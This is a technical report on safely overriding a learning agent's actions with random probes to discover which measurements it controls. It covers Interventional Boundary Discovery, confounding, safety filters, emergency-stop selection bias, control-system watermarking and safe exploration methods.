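# Safe exploration during a probing phase: overriding an agent's actions and the assumption of stationary causal structure

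## What a probing phase is and what it assumes

A probing phase is a short period in which an agent deliberately varies its actions to learn what they affect. The agent may be a robot, an aircraft's control software or the program that runs a chemical plant. Such agents can often influence only a small fraction of the measurements they receive, and they learn faster if they know which ones. The usual method is to override the agent by temporarily replacing the actions it would have chosen with random ones. This is acceptable only if the random actions do no harm, and it works only if the system follows the same rules throughout the test.

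Suppose a robot arm on a factory bench has sensors that report its joint angles, the room temperature and the position of a person walking nearby. The arm's software receives all of this as unlabelled columns of numbers and has to work out which columns the motors affect.

### Why watching is not enough

Logging the readings and looking for ones that move with the motors can't reliably show what the motors affect. Suppose the factory runs the arm hard during the day shift and gently at night, and that by day the room is warmer and more people walk past. Motor effort then rises and falls with the thermometer and with the person's whereabouts, although the motors affect neither. The shift schedule is a confounder, a common cause of the action and of a measured quantity, which makes the two correlate without one causing the other.

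Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, give a small model of how badly this can go. A hidden cause C drives both the action a and a distractor d, which is their word for a measured quantity that the agent's actions do not affect. The action in turn drives a real state variable s one step later:

aₜ = Cₜ + ξₜ  dₜ = Cₜ + εₜ  sₜ₊₁ = βaₜ + ηₜ

The terms ξ, ε and η are independent noise. If C has variance 1, β is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the action and the distractor but 1 in the state variable, then the distractor's correlation with the action is 0.99 and the state variable's is only 0.71. A program that ranks readings by how closely they track the action will place the thermometer (the distractor) above the joint (the state variable). Collecting more data won't change the ranking, because these are the true correlations.

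If a random number generator chooses the action instead, C no longer influences it, so the correlation between action and distractor drops to zero. The state variable still correlates with the action at 0.71, provided the random commands are spread as widely as the old ones.

Babies seem to do something similar. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which a researcher tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to an infant's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. A simple liking for moving things would explain why three-month-olds learned to kick, but infants also alternated between kicking and lying still, and watched what happened in each case. By lying still they gave up some of the fun, but they could compare what happened with and without kicking.

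The standard notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An intervention sets a variable from outside. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the do-operator, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x and deletes every arrow that enters X, while keeping the arrows that leave it. So P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y when X happens to equal x, generally differs from P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y when somebody makes X equal x. For the thermometer, the conditional distribution changes with motor effort, but the distribution under do does not.

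Real interventions are rarely this clean. *Causality, mediation and time* (Aalen, Røysland and colleagues, 2012) cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's objection that people who put a policy into effect usually disturb many other things too. Pearl replied that deleting arrows is a symbolic operation, not a claim about what an experimenter can physically do. In medicine, real interventions differ widely from the symbolic one, since someone who gives up smoking may gain weight or start again. Intervening on a robot comes much closer, because its software can disconnect the usual decision rule and send the motors a random number.

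Even with a robot, an override can affect other variables without going through the motor commands. According to Yiu and colleagues, an ideal intervention comes from outside the system, acts directly on its target, and reaches other variables only through that target. Suppose a sign on the door announces the random runs, and the operator stays away from the bench because of it. The operator's position will then differ between random and ordinary runs, though no motor command caused the difference.

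Roboticists used random probing well before 2026. In *Morphology-Agnostic Visual Robotic Control*, Yang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2019) had a cheap robot arm carry out about 100 small random commands in some 20 seconds while a camera watched. They scored each point in the picture by the mutual information between its movement and the commands, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Most versions of the method were nearly perfect at finding the arm's last link or the tool in its gripper, while a cruder rule that picked whatever moved most did very poorly. Mutual information fails in the example with the hidden cause C, but it works on Yang's arm because the commands were random, so the source of the actions matters more here than the choice of statistic.

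### Interventional Boundary Discovery

In March 2026 Liu, Cheng and Bogdan turned random probing into a general test called Interventional Boundary Discovery. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Control engineers also use the word, and in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) treat "policy" as another name for a feedback controller. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one run.

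The test is meant to find the agent's "Causal Sphere of Influence", the set of controllable dimensions. A measured quantity is a controllable dimension if setting some component of the action to some value, in the sense of the do-operator, changes the distribution of that quantity one or more steps later. Indirect effects count, so if the person by the bench steps back whenever the arm swings, the person's position is controllable under this definition.

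The tester collects two sets of runs that begin from the same distribution of starting states. The baseline branch uses a ready-made policy of wave-like motions with a little feedback. The randomised branch replaces every action with a uniform draw from the whole range of permitted actions. A statistical comparison then checks each measurement for a difference between the branches. The output is a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which measurements to keep, and the agent trains with the others hidden. By default each branch has 80 runs of 200 steps, for 32,000 steps in total. In simulated tasks with up to 100 distractors, agents with the mask mostly learned about as well as agents given the true list of measurements to keep.

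### The four assumptions

Liu and colleagues state four assumptions: decomposability, action overrideability, stationary causal structure during probing, and faithfulness together with sensitivity of the statistic.

Decomposability means that each measurement is either fully driven by the agent or fully independent of it. This is the least worrying of the four assumptions because the paper relaxes it in an experiment with mixed measurements.

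Faithfulness means a real causal path leaves a trace in the data, and sensitivity means the chosen summary of each run picks up that trace. Both can fail on the factory bench. The motors give off heat, so there is an arrow from the motors to the thermometer. But the heat may take an hour to register, and by default the test checks at most ten steps ahead. And if a thermostat cancels the heat exactly, the data will show no effect at any delay.

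Overrideability means that the tester can replace the agent's chosen action with a random one at every step of the randomised runs. Liu and colleagues call this natural in simulation and say that on hardware it "requires a safe-exploration protocol", which they don't supply.

They leave the reader to work out how long the probing would take on a robot arm and how the arm would be reset. Yang's arm executed about five commands a second. At that rate, 32,000 steps would take an hour and three quarters, and for half of that time the arm would be moving under random commands of any permitted size. A person or mechanism would also have to return it to a starting position for each of the 160 runs. Yang and colleagues needed 20 seconds. They kept every command small for accuracy, because the same command moves a point differently when the arm is in a different pose, but small commands are also less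 likely to make the arm hit anything.

Liu and colleagues note that the test works with any distribution of actions that is independent of the confounders. They chose the uniform distribution because it disturbs the system most. A tester can therefore use gentler actions, but weak effects will be harder to detect.

A protocol for the arm would start from a safe set, the states from which the system can still be kept within its safety limits. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) formally defines this as a set in which no state is itself a failure and every state has some available action that leads to another state in the set. Whether a state is safe depends on speed as well as position, so an arm ten centimetres from a person's head is in the safe set if it is moving slowly enough to stop in time.

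The protocol would also need a backup policy, a known and cautious way of acting that keeps the system in the safe set. For many robots this is braking to a standstill. A safety filter checks each proposed action and, as Schoellig and colleagues describe it, lets the action through if it is safe and modifies it otherwise. When the backup is braking, the check has to cover a longer period than the robot takes to stop. A filter that blocks commands whenever the person comes close creates a problem for the test, because it makes the executed action depend on the person again.

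Causal stationarity, as Butler and colleagues define it, means that a shift in time leaves the causal model unchanged, so each variable depends on its causes in the same way at every moment. A process can be causally stationary without being statistically stationary. Their example is a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus fresh noise. Its variance grows without limit, so it is not statistically stationary, but the rule that produces it never changes. Similarly, a sensor reading can drift far while the system's causal structure stays the same, whereas a cable coming loose suddenly changes that structure by removing an arrow from the causal graph.

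Definitions of stationary causal structure differ in strictness. *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity* (2018) requires only that the same causal relationships exist at all times. *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) also requires the distribution of the noise to stay the same. The wording of Liu and colleagues' assumption fits the weaker definition, but their test depends on the stronger one because it compares distributions. If the thermometer becomes noisier halfway through for unrelated reasons, the two branches can differ even though no arrow has changed.

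This assumption is easy to meet in simulation, because the equations don't change and the whole probe takes under three minutes. It is harder to meet on a factory bench, where the probe takes an hour and three quarters and conditions change as the motors warm up, the shift changes, or somebody opens a window.

The assumption is also limited to the probing phase, but the agent computes its mask once and relies on it throughout training. In the closing lines of the paper's first version, the authors write that environments that change, through wear or because other agents adapt, "would require periodic re-probing". They leave open how to spread the burden of repeated probes. They also list as unsolved the case of distractors whose statistics shift with the agent's policy as it learns.

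According to the 2018 paper on structural stationarity, a researcher who knows when a change happened can still rely on the assumption separately before and after it. If the maintenance log shows that the arm got a new gripper on Tuesday, Monday's mask was good until then, but the arm now needs a new probe. This is harder with gradual wear, which has no single date to log.

### Safe, valid and still true

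It is easy to confuse three questions about a probing phase: whether the probe is safe, whether its result is valid, and how long the result stays true. We learn little about the others by answering one. For example, an arm that moves by a millimetre will hurt nobody but may detect nothing, and a mask that is correct when it is made can be out of date by the next morning.

Mathematical proof is the most general evidence of safety, but it is only as good as the model behind it. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, for example, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) guarantee that detours to gather information are safe when the form of the equations is known, disturbances stay within a bound and the sensors show the full state. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor. Simulation can expose a mistake in the algorithm but not damage that the simulator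 doesn't represent, such as a cracked gear or a broken wrist, so hardware trials, plant records and accident reports count for more here.

The ranking is nearly reversed for validity. Checking a mask requires ground truth about which readings the agent controls. Researchers have this in simulation because they added the distractors themselves. Proofs about error rates also help, to the extent that their assumptions hold. On real equipment, the ground truth has to come from another source. For example, Yang and colleagues marked the tip of each tool by hand.

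How long a result lasts is the hardest of the three to study. A single probe, however careful, can't establish this because the changes that matter happen afterwards. Researchers need evidence collected over time, from repeated probes of the same machine, experiments that alter the system partway through, and operating records that show when its behaviour changed.

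## What random actions reveal, and what safety limits take away

Interventional Boundary Discovery compares how each measurement moves under ordinary commands and under random ones. Safety limits alter the random commands and sometimes also which runs end up in the data. The test's arithmetic determines which of these changes only weaken it and which make it give wrong answers.

### The test step by step

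Each of the 160 runs (80 baseline and 80 randomised, all of 200 steps) produces a column of numbers for each measurement. The numbers within a column aren't independent, because a joint is usually close to where it was one step earlier. So Liu and colleagues reduce each column to a single summary, the mean absolute change over h steps:

Δₕ = average of |o(t + h) − o(t)| over t = 0, h, 2h, …

Here o(t) is the measurement at step t. They compute the summary for h = 1, 5 and 10, averaging 200, 40 and 20 changes per run. The longer gaps are for effects that take several steps to arrive because they pass through several other variables.

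For each measurement and each gap, the tester now has 80 summaries per branch. Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/80 + v₂/80)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages and v₁ and v₂ the variances. The formula allows the branches to have different variances, which is useful when one of them consists of random jerks. A large t, positive or negative, gives a small p-value, the probability of a difference at least this big if the branches were really the same.

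A test of 56 measurements at three gaps makes 168 comparisons, and some of them will give small p-values by luck. To correct for the three gaps, the tester uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each measurement's smallest p-value by three, so p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.2 give a corrected value of 0.012. The tester then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across measurements, which is meant to hold the false discovery rate, the expected share of distractors among the measurements kept, to 5%. For d measurements, the tester sorts the corrected p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/d, and keeps every measurement up to the last one that falls below its threshold. With 56 measurements, the first threshold is about 0.0009 and the sixth about 0.0054.

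The false discovery rate was 8.7% in one set of 60 simulated probes. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way, and Liu and colleagues had built some of their distractors to imitate the real state variables. They then tried the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which holds under any kind of dependence because it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, or about 4.6 for 56 measurements. The false discovery rate fell to zero, and the test still found 95.4% of the controllable dimensions, down from 97.5%. They kept the looser correction as their default, but the stricter one seems worth the small loss in detection for anyone who can probe a machine only once.

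### What the test can miss

Liu and colleagues prove that a causal path from the actions to a measurement will produce a difference between the branches if faithfulness holds and the summary picks up the change. Where faithfulness fails, as when the thermostat exactly cancels the motors' heat, more runs won't reveal the path.

Δ summarizes how much a measurement changes from step to step, so it misses an effect that only shifts the measurement's level. Suppose the motors' electrical cabinet stays near 31 degrees throughout the random runs and 28 degrees throughout the baseline runs, and fluctuates by the same tenth of a degree in both. The step-to-step changes are identical, so Δ shows no difference. When Liu and colleagues added six measurements of this kind to three simulated tasks, the standard test detected none of them in one task and fewer than 7% in the other two.

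A second family of tests, on the average level of each run, found all six every time. It can't replace the first family, because its recall of controllable dimensions on the ordinary benchmark was 0.35 to 0.49 lower. Running both families together lowered precision by at most a few points, and the authors recommend doing so wherever the tester doesn't know how each measurement arises, which is the case for most real machines.

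The proof also implicitly assumes that the actions in the two branches differ enough. If the baseline policy already sent uniform random commands, the branches would be identical and the mask would be empty, however strongly the motors moved the joints. This is unlikely by default, because smooth waves and random jerks are very different, but safety limits make the branches more similar.

### The confounding example in numbers

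The earlier model with a hidden cause C also shows how the two-branch test makes use of randomisation. Take noisier values than before:

a = C + ξ  s′ = a + η  d = C + ε

C has variance 1, and the noise terms ξ, η and ε have standard deviations of 0.5, 2 and 0.5. The action a and the distractor d each have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. They share only C, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The controllable measurement s′ has variance 1.25 + 4 = 5.25, and its correlation with the action is 1.25/√(1.25 × 5.25) = 0.49. Mutual information with the action is also higher for the distractor (0.51) than for the controllable measurement (0.14).

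As before, random commands with the same spread remove the distractor's correlation with the action and leave that of s′ unchanged, here at 0.49.

Liu and colleagues built such a hidden cause into three simulated tasks, where it influenced both the baseline actions and 12 added distractors. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 for a perfect mask and falls whenever the mask keeps a distractor or misses a controllable dimension. Selection by mutual information scored 0.92 without the hidden cause and 0.40 with it, and on average kept 8.5 of the 12 distractors. The randomised test scored 0.93 without the hidden cause and 0.95 with it.

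The two-branch test compares Δ, though, not correlations with the action. If C takes a fresh value at every step, the average one-step change in d is 1.26 in both branches. For s′ it is 2.59 under the baseline policy, and 3.00 if the random commands are uniform between −3 and 3. Eighty runs per branch are plenty to detect this difference. But if the random commands had the same spread as the baseline ones, the average change in s′ would be practically 2.59 in both branches, and the test would find no difference despite the correlation of 0.49.

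### The price of gentle probing

On hardware, commands between −3 and 3 may be out of the question. A gentler way to probe is to leave the policy in charge, add a small random signal e to each action, log e, and check which measurements correlate with it. If a measurement responds to the action with gain g, and everything else that moves it has variance σ², the number of steps needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × σ² / (g × size of e)²

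where the size is the standard deviation of e. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the signal quadruples the data.

The two-branch test does much worse with small signals. Added noise that averages to zero doesn't move a measurement in any particular direction. It only widens its spread, and the variance rises with the square of the signal. Detecting a difference that shrinks with the square of the signal takes an amount of data that grows with the inverse fourth power. In the model above, with a gap of one step and no correction for multiple comparisons, the two approaches need about this much:

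| Size of the added signal | Steps, using the logged signal | Runs of 200 steps in each branch, two-branch test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 165 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 659 | 1,850 |

Yang and colleagues' arm takes five commands a second, so the middle row means 33 seconds of probing with the logged signal and two hours and forty minutes without it. A tester who has to keep random actions small should therefore log them and use the log. The two-branch test doesn't need this record, but it does need large, obvious differences between the branches.

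Cleverer random signals help only up to a point. Ito and Proutiere (2026), in *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, prove lower limits on how much data any method needs when the random inputs average to zero and have limited power. Their task is to learn how a linear system's state evolves. For a system with one state variable, xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ, where w is noise of variance 1 and a lies between −1 and 1, their bound works out as

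number of steps − 1 ≥ (1 − a²) × ln(1/(3δ)) / (2ε² × (1 + b²ū))

where ε is the permitted error, δ the permitted chance of failure and ū the power of the random input. Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound. With several state variables, the direction that the input excites least sets the limit, so the best input puts more power where the system responds weakly.

The 1 in the last bracket comes from natural disturbances, which supply some data even when ū is zero. These data help estimate a but not b, which Ito and Proutiere assume the tester already knows. For example, random knocks to an arm show how it settles but not what its motors do, so they don't help a tester who wants to know what the agent controls.

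Too little excitation can also produce a flawed model that looks fine. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) describes a simulation in which a controller runs the system while researchers vary the size of an added signal. When the signal was smallest, nearly all of the input came from the controller's reactions. Models fitted directly to these data passed a test of regulation but failed badly at predicting the system without the controller. When the signal was five times as large, models fitted the same way did about as well as those from a more careful method.

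### Secret signals in control systems

Security engineers, who already know which readings respond to the commands, make the same trade between signal size and disturbance to test whether the readings are genuine. In 2010 the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack. Because replayed readings were once real, they have the right average, spread and pattern over time, so checking their statistics may not expose the replay.

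Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small, secret random signal, later called a watermark, to every command. A recording of past readings then carries the effect of an earlier watermark instead of the current one. *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) gives a short derivation of the resulting difference. The controller predicts each new reading from the previous reading and the command it sent, including the watermark, and subtracts the prediction. In normal operation, the remainder is random noise uncorrelated with the watermark. During a replay, the controller subtracts the effect of a watermark that the recording doesn't contain, so the remainder has covariance −BΣ with the watermark, where B is the effect of commands on the state and Σ is the watermark's variance.

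Satchidanandan and Kumar consider a harder case, in which an attacker controls the sensor and knows the policy. Without a watermark, the attacker can work out every command from the false readings, simulate a plant with its own random noise, and report the simulated readings. The controller cannot distinguish these from a real plant's readings. With a watermark, the controller can run two checks on the variance of its prediction errors. The variance must match that of the natural noise when the prediction includes the watermark, and exceed it by a known amount when the prediction leaves the watermark out. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a sensor that passes both checks forever can distort the readings only by an amount whose average power is zero.

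"Forever" is a strong condition, and in a finite time the engineer has to accept some delay and some false alarms. The proof also assumes that the plant's equations are known and fixed. If a worn actuator responds more weakly, accurate readings will fail the checks too, and Satchidanandan and Kumar acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish attacked components from faulty ones.

In their simplest case, a watermark that adds a tenth to the variance of the disturbances hitting the plant also adds a tenth to the long-run variance of the plant's state. More generally, Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, report Mo and Sinopoli's result that the extra control cost and the expected rise in the alarm statistic are both proportional to the watermark's variance. Halving the watermark's amplitude therefore cuts both to a quarter.

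In the simulations of *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), the designers accepted a watermark that raised the control cost by 40%. Limiting this cost may weaken detection. In an experiment with a physical stepper motor in *DynaMark* (2025), one of the automatic tuning methods compared kept the cost low by settling on watermarks that were apparently too weak to detect a replay reliably.

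### What a safety filter does to the test

The derivation that follows is this report's own and uses definitions from Liu and colleagues, who don't analyse safety filters. On the factory bench, a filter might replace fast commands with slow ones whenever a person stands near the arm. The executed command would then depend again on whether a person is nearby, which seems to undo the randomisation.

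For the two-branch test it does no such damage. Suppose the person takes no notice of the arm, so that their position is a true distractor. Its next value depends on its past, on hidden causes such as the shift schedule, and on chance:

dₜ₊₁ = F(dₜ, Cₜ, noise)

The action doesn't appear in F, so the whole sequence of positions has the same distribution under every rule for choosing actions, including one that reacts to the person, as a filter does. Δ therefore has the same distribution in both branches, and filtering creates no false positives, provided that the runs start from the same conditions and the system doesn't drift between the branches.

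The experiment with the hidden cause supports this. Its baseline actions were correlated with 12 distractors, much as a filter would correlate actions with a person's position. Even so, the two-branch test kept an average of only 0.2 of the 12 distractors in one task and none in the other two.

The filter does reduce the test's statistical power. In the linear model, s′ changed by an average of 3.00 in one step under random commands between −3 and 3, compared with 2.59 under the baseline policy. If a filter cuts off every command beyond ±2 in both branches, the averages become about 2.83 and 2.55. The gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.28, so the tester needs roughly twice as many runs to detect it.

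Blocking some actions altogether also limits what can be concluded from a finding that an action has no effect. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) study robots that can influence an object only in some situations, such as when it is within reach. They prove that if the object's next state depends on the action under any one policy, it does so under every policy with full support, meaning every policy that gives each possible action some chance of occurring. A finding of no dependence therefore rules out influence only if the policy that produced it had full support. A filtered policy lacks full support, so a finding of dependence still holds, but a finding of no dependence covers only the actions that the filter allowed.

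Suppose a cup stands on the bench and the filter never lets the arm get close to it. The probe will classify the cup as uncontrollable, which is correct for practical purposes as long as the filter stays the same. If somebody later loosens the filter, the agent will be able to knock over the cup, but the mask will still hide the cup's position from it.

### When the executed action misleads

Many other methods relate each outcome to the action that the machine executed, for example by regression, instead of comparing branches. The filter is a serious problem for these methods. Chang and Geng (2026) state in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that an action counts as an intervention in Pearl's sense only if the agent sets it independently of the variable's usual causes. The filter breaks this condition.

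Suppose the random generator picks "fast" or "slow" with equal probability, the person is near 30% of the time, and the filter turns "fast" into "slow" whenever the person is near. The person is then never near when the arm moves fast, and is near 46% of the time (0.30 out of 0.65) when it moves slowly. A regression on executed speed would make it look as if fast movement drives people away. Grouping the trials by the generator's original pick instead gives the correct result, which is that the person is near 30% of the time in both groups.

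The tester should log the random draw before it reaches the filter and treat the draw as the intervention. The tester can then estimate the effect of requesting a fast movement, which is smaller than the effect of making one because the filter blocks some requests.

The tester can recover the effect of the movement itself by using the draw as an instrument. An instrument must shift the action and may affect the outcome only through it (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). In the example, drawing "fast" raises the share of fast movements from 0% to 70%. If it also raises the motor temperature by 0.7 degrees on average, the effect of an actual fast movement is 0.7/0.7 = 1 degree. This is the effect when nobody is near, since fast movements happen only then.

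The second requirement is easy to violate. If the filter beeps each time it blocks a command, and the person steps back at the beep, then the draw affects the person other than through the arm's movement. Dividing by 0.7 would then not give the effect of that movement. The simple comparison by draw stays valid because the agent's commands do move the person, though only with the help of the beeper.

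Control engineers have the same problem when they study a machine with its controller switched on, because the controller reacts to disturbances that also affect the measurements. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) splits the executed input into an unknown feedback part and a known injected part, and uses the injected part as the instrument. The engineer doesn't need to know how the feedback works, but the injected signal must have enough influence on the total input. A filter that blocks most random commands will leave a weak instrument and a noisy estimate.

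An alternative to using the draw is to condition on all the direct causes of the action. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, show that ordinary conditional probabilities then equal causal ones. They argue that an agent learning from its own experience normally meets this condition, since it has access to whatever determined its actions. A filter with its own sensors can violate the condition. If the proximity sensor is wired to the filter and its readings never reach the agent's log, the agent lacks one of the causes of what it did. If the log does contain them, the tester can compare fast and slow movements in the runs where nobody was near, but not in the runs where somebody was, because every movement in those was slow.

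### Runs that end in an emergency stop

Deleting runs that had an emergency stop can make an effect appear where there is none. A tester may be tempted to delete them because the stop seems to spoil the run.

Suppose again that the person ignores the arm and is near it in 30% of runs. The arm stops whenever the person is near and the arm is moving fast. It moves fast in 10% of baseline runs and 60% of randomised runs, because random commands are more violent. Out of 1,000 runs in each branch, the tester would get:

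| | Baseline | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the person near | 300 | 300 |
| Runs that end in a stop | 30 | 180 |
| Remaining runs with the person near | 270 | 120 |
| Remaining runs in total | 970 | 820 |
| Share of remaining runs with the person near | 28% | 15% |

The stop depends on both the arm's speed and the person's position, so when the tester keeps only the runs without a stop, the two look related even though they aren't. In those runs, the person is nearby about half as often under random commands, so the arm seems to control the person.

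Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely. With 80 runs in each branch, the false difference is about two standard errors, so it often won't be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With 800 runs in each branch, it is about six standard errors and will still be significant after the correction.

The remedy is to keep every run in the branch where it began and to continue recording after a stop until all 200 steps have passed. The share of runs with the person near is then 30% in both branches. The arm stands still for part of those runs, which reduces the amount of random motion and makes the test somewhat less powerful. Medical statisticians accept a similar loss when they analyse patients by assigned group, whether or not the patients finished the treatment.

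Ending the recording at the stop is a milder form of the same error. It shortens only the runs where the person was near and the arm was moving fast, and most of those runs are in the randomised branch.

What people do after a stop also matters. If the operator walks over to restart the arm, the operator's position depends on the arm's actions, and the test will correctly flag that dependence. A tester who wants to know whether people react to the arm's movement should keep the arm stopped and the operator in place until the planned end of the run.

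## Ways to deviate from a policy and return safely

A tester needs some prior knowledge of a machine to probe it safely. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that without any model, the only way to find out that an action is dangerous is to try it. Methods for safe deviation differ mainly in how much the tester must know. Some need equations of motion, while others need only one safe setting and a limit on how quickly things can get worse.

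### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is 2 m from a wall and rolling towards it at 1 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². The tester wants to send it random accelerations between these limits, each for 0.1 seconds. A simple safety filter would allow the next random action only if the cart could still stop before the wall after full acceleration, the worst possible draw.

When it brakes at 1 m/s², a cart with speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop. A step of full acceleration covers 0.1v + 0.005 metres and adds 0.1 m/s to the speed. If every draw turns out to be the worst one, the filter's calculations are:

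| Step | Distance to the wall afterwards (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.895 | 1.1 | 0.605 | allow |
| 2 | 1.780 | 1.2 | 0.720 | allow |
| 3 | 1.655 | 1.3 | 0.845 | allow |
| 4 | 1.520 | 1.4 | 0.980 | allow |
| 5 | 1.375 | 1.5 | 1.125 | allow |
| 6 | 1.220 | 1.6 | 1.280 | refuse |

The filter blocks the sixth step because the cart would then need 1.28 m to stop but have only 1.22 m. Instead, the cart brakes after the fifth step and stops 25 cm from the wall.

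Five worst-case draws in a row are unlikely. If every draw were zero, the cart would coast at 1 m/s and the filter would allow thirteen steps. So the tester typically gets about a second of random motion before the cart has to back up and start again.

This filter allows or blocks each draw before the random number generator makes it, so the allowed draws are still uniform. A filter that checked each draw afterwards and blocked only the dangerous ones would allow more movement, but the allowed draws would no longer be uniform.

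The cart is provably safe because it can stop initially, and the filter allows a random action only if the cart can still stop afterwards. So the cart can always stop, however many random actions it has taken. Several more elaborate methods use the same argument with a fallback other than stopping.

### A detour that has to rejoin the backup plan

The cart's filter needs exact figures for the motor and the brakes, whereas the gatekeeper framework of Naveed and colleagues needs only the form of the equations and a range for each unknown number in them, such as a drag coefficient between 0 and 0.8. They designed it for a robot that can make detours during a mission to learn about its own dynamics. Their example is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

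The planner first computes a backup trajectory, a cautious route to the goal. The drone won't follow it exactly, because the drone's drag is uncertain and disturbances push it off course. So the planner surrounds the route with a tube that contains the drone's true state for every drag coefficient in the range and every disturbance up to a fixed limit. A tracking controller keeps the drone inside the tube, and the whole tube has to stay clear of obstacles.

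Next, the planner searches for detours lasting two seconds, four seconds, six seconds and so on. Each detour has to end in the state, including speed, that the backup trajectory would have reached by then. At this stage the planner ignores obstacles and looks for motion that reveals a lot about the unknown numbers without too large a penalty. It then computes a tube around each detour and discards the detour if the tube leaves the safe set.

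The planner predicts how much a detour would teach the drone by working out which drag coefficients the drone still couldn't tell apart afterwards. Two values are indistinguishable if their predicted accelerations never differ by more than twice the disturbance limit, because disturbances could then explain the difference. In the simpler of the two drone models, the deceleration from drag is the coefficient times the square of the drone's speed. Suppose disturbances can reach 0.1 m/s². At 1 m/s, two coefficients have to differ by more than 0.2 for the drone to tell them apart, but at 3 m/s a difference of about 0.02 is enough. The drone learns much more from flying fast, but has less room for error near a wall.

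The detour also has to fit a budget. The planner adds up the cost of the mission so far, the cost of following the backup trajectory to the end, and the extra cost of the detour. If the total exceeds the budget, it discards the detour. It scores the remaining ones by

score = e^(−λT) × predicted reduction in uncertainty

where T is the length of the detour and λ sets how strongly the planner prefers short ones. The drone flies the detour with the highest score. If no detour passes both checks, it follows the backup trajectory for the next two seconds. Either way, the planner then uses the new measurements to rule out some drag coefficients, computes a new backup trajectory and starts again.

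The safety proof works like the cart's. It shows that every stretch of flight is safe and ends at a state from which a safe plan exists. It requires that the true coefficients lie in the starting range and stay constant, and that the drone stays in its tube. The proof that the mission stays within budget also assumes that a backup trajectory never uses more of the budget when uncertainty falls.

Naveed and colleagues simulated two drone flights, with the total cost capped at 110% of the cost of following the backup plan alone. In the first, the drone reduced its uncertainty about a single drag coefficient by 88%, largely by making a six-second detour. The flight's total cost was only 82.5% of the backup plan's, because the better drag estimate let the drone plan less cautiously.

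The second flight had two unknown coefficients and passed through a narrow corridor, where many detours failed the tube check. One coefficient's range shrank from 0–0.50 to 0–0.33, and the other's shrank from 0–0.80 to 0.25–0.34. The flight cost 81.3% as much as the backup plan.

This method's safety check needs known equations only for whatever could cause harm, so a tester can use it while still learning which measurements an agent controls. On the factory bench, the tester needs a model of how the arm moves but not of the thermometer.

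The proof would also cover detours that don't come from an optimiser, such as a random sequence of commands followed by a return leg, if the whole sequence passed the tube check. As with any safety filter, the tester would have to log the rejected sequences too.

### Starting timidly and growing bolder

Liu and Khosravi (2026) write in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* that earlier methods for safe excitation often depend on knowledge that may be hard to get. One needs recordings of safe trajectories, and another needs a safe region and a controller that keeps the system inside it. A third starts from a single action that the tester knows is safe. A fourth doesn't need a controller that keeps the system in a safe region, but it has to stop and reset the system between short runs.

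Liu and Khosravi wanted to do without these. They consider systems whose output is a weighted sum of recent inputs plus noise, with unknown weights. The tester supplies a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights and can be very broad. The method uses this prior to build an uncertainty set that contains nearly all the plausible weights. At each step, it allows only inputs that keep the output within its limits for every combination of weights in the set.

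In the simplest case, the output is the input multiplied by a single weight g. Suppose the output has to stay between −4 and 4. If g could be anything from 0 to 8, the input can't safely exceed 0.5. Once the data have narrowed g to between 1 and 2, the input can go up to 2. Probing therefore starts with small inputs and moves to larger ones as the range of possible values for g shrinks.

New data can move the set of weights as well as shrink it, so a planned sequence of inputs that was safe for every weight in the old set might be unsafe for some weight in the new one. Liu and Khosravi avoid this by replacing the set only when the new one fits inside the old one and still has the required probability of containing the true weights.

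Each new set has a small chance of missing the true weights. The method makes these chances shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds a chosen value δ. For example, chances of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on add up to 5%. The system then stays within its limits throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

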